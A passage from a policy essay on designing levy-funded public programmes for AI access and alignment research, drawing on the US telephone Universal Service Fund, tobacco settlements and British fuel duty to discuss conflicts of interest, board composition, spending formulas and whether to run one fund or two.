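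An AI access law that named "chatbots" or a particular kind of chip could quickly go out of date. The American telephone statute defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service and requires the FCC to update it. That approach is better, as long as the AI law also specifies who qualifies and on what conditions.

Spending quickly has risks too. The telephone fund's Lifeline programme usually pays companies $9.25 a month for each poor household they serve. The FCC has banned one of the largest providers from the programme for widespread violations, according to Law360's *FCC Pulls Major Provider From Lifeline, Citing Violations*. The provider's practices included switching customers back after they had moved to a competitor. An AI company paid for each active user would be similarly tempted, so the fund should confirm some of the switches with the users themselves.

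### Whether a state that lives off AI will regulate it less

Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that leading AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a fund for the government and citizens. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* opposes this partly because the government would then want AI companies to stay valuable. But it acknowledges that this incentive is not decisive. Britain taxes fossil fuels heavily and still promotes electric cars, and governments restrict cigarettes even though they tax them.

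Two British examples are fairly strong evidence that a government can restrict a product even when it earns a lot from taxing it. Fuel duty raises about £24 billion a year, or 2% of the government's revenue, yet Britain plans to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030. It has also banned branded cigarette packets, despite earning about £8 billion a year from tobacco duty.

American states behaved differently when they depended on particular companies. Under a 1998 settlement, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond because their states needed the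 payments. In a typical recent year, the states have also spent less than 3% of their tobacco income on preventing smoking.

The amount raised probably matters as much as the form. A 1% levy on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise $1.18 billion, or about 0.02% of US federal revenue, which is too little to influence a finance minister. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give a public fund a half stake in the largest AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill, value that stake at $7 trillion in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. A 3% annual payout would give the public $210 billion, or about 4% of federal revenue, which is twice fuel duty's share of British revenue. At the same valuation and payout rate, Altman's 5% would bring in $21 billion, or 0.4% of federal revenue.

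Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider voluntary stakes more dangerous than a tax because companies could secretly offer shares in exchange for lighter regulation, whereas a tax applies to every company on published terms. Their argument is persuasive about bargaining, but a government that owned half the industry would still lose money whenever it restricted it. The Sanders bill tries to address this conflict of interest by giving the shares to an independent bipartisan commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. That would protect the commission's decisions from politicians who wanted higher dividends, but it would not stop those politicians from weakening AI law.

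The alignment fund would depend on AI far more than the government would, since all its income would come from the industry. If regulators paused the release of new models and AI revenue fell by half, the fund would lose half its income, so its managers might hesitate to support a pause. They should therefore have no part in regulating AI, and the fund needs enough reserves to survive a pause.

### Rules for a new fund

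Each of these faults has a figure that would reveal it early, if the law required someone to publish it.

| Fault | Figure to publish | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| The levy covers less and less of the industry | Share of all AI revenue that the levy reaches | Falls by a tenth in two years |
| The fund hoards money | Income not yet promised to any project | More than a year's income |
| Payers influence research | Share of grant money decided by people with recent industry income | Anything above zero |
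| Payers set the targets | Share of the fund's targets that first appeared in an industry proposal | More than a quarter |
| The levy replaces public money | The government's own spending on the same work, after inflation | Any fall |
| Providers invent or trap users | Share of users who return to their old provider within 60 days | Twice the average of other providers |
| Money goes to other purposes | Share of income spent on the purpose in the law | Less than 90% over three years |

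The warning levels are judgements, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. Reaching a warning level should lead to a public explanation within a fixed time rather than an automatic penalty, because a figure can change for innocent reasons.

#### The board

The makeup of USAC's board is a warning for compute funds. Gorsuch pointed out that most of its directors represent either the companies that pay into the Universal Service Fund or groups that benefit from it, such as schools and libraries. The companies pass the cost to their customers and often receive subsidies, so hardly anyone on the board has a reason to keep spending down.

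A new fund could have a seven-member board with staggered six-year terms. Legislators from the governing party could choose three members and those from the opposition another three, all from a list drawn up by the national science academy. Those six could then choose the chair. The board should exclude current grant holders, government ministers, and anyone who has worked for or owned shares in a levy-paying company in the past three years.

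These rules would exclude many of the best alignment researchers, who have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. They could still advise on the technical quality of proposals if they declared their interests, did not judge anything that affected a former employer, and left the final decision to others. Companies could comment on the budget in public but not vote on it.

In the United States, the board should not set the rate either. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the majority in the telephone case, but warned that giving such power to an agency whose leaders the president could not dismiss would raise a serious constitutional problem. If Congress fixes the rate and the board only awards grants, the board is less exposed to that objection.

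#### Spending and surpluses

A simple formula can protect researchers from sudden cuts without letting money pile up indefinitely. The fund spends each year's income in three equal parts over the following three years:

spending this year = (income over the previous three years) / 3

Suppose the levy raises $300 million in its first year, $600 million in its second and $900 million in its third, but AI revenue then collapses and the levy raises only $180 million a year. The fund spends $600 million in the fourth year, $560 million in the fifth, $420 million in the sixth and $180 million in the seventh. Researchers have time to finish their projects, and the fund never spends money it has not collected. The slow start also suits a field that is short of experienced people, although a legislature that wanted to start sooner could add an initial sum from general taxation.

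If the board cannot find enough good projects, it should carry the unspent money forward for one year, then use any surplus to reduce the following year's levy. The telephone fund works roughly like this, since USAC has to adjust the next quarter's collections if it collects too much or too little. Under such a rule, a government could not gain by blocking the fund's grants and keeping the balance, as happened with nuclear waste.

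The fund should publish its accounts every quarter. The independent reviewers who report every five years should receive no grants from the fund and no income from the industry. They would need to check whether the definition of alignment work is still sensible and whether the levy still reaches the companies that matter.

### One fund or two

One board for both alignment and access would have some advantages. It could delay giving a million people a new kind of AI agent that it knew had an unsolved fault. With separate boards, the alignment board would know about the fault but have no say in the release, and the access board might judge itself by the number of users. A single fund would also save some administrative costs, and the popularity of the access program might protect alignment funding from budget cuts.

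A shared budget would put the alignment research at risk, however. Suppose a fund spends $900 million on access and $300 million on alignment, and the cost of access rises by 20%. Paying the extra $180 million out of the alignment budget would cut that budget by 60%. If people had a legal right to the service, the board would have to make that cut.

The board would also have a conflict of interest. It would pay for research into the faults of models that it was giving to the public, and a bad result would reflect badly on its own service. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until 1975, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the commission because critics had lost confidence that it could do both.

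The more the access fund raises the risk, the more the two boards need to cooperate. If the fund gives people a model that anyone can already use for free, it adds little danger, and the alignment board has no good reason to interfere. If it gives many new users access to agents that can spend money or run code for hours, it could multiply the damage from a fault that researchers already know about.

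Two funds with separate boards would therefore be better, though a single levy could supply both. Britain already divides its gambling levy among several bodies in fixed proportions. The law could let the alignment board delay a new feature on the public service for up to six months if it published evidence of a serious fault. The board would have no power to withdraw the basic service. After the delay, the access board could introduce the feature, but it would have to publish its reasons if the fault remained.
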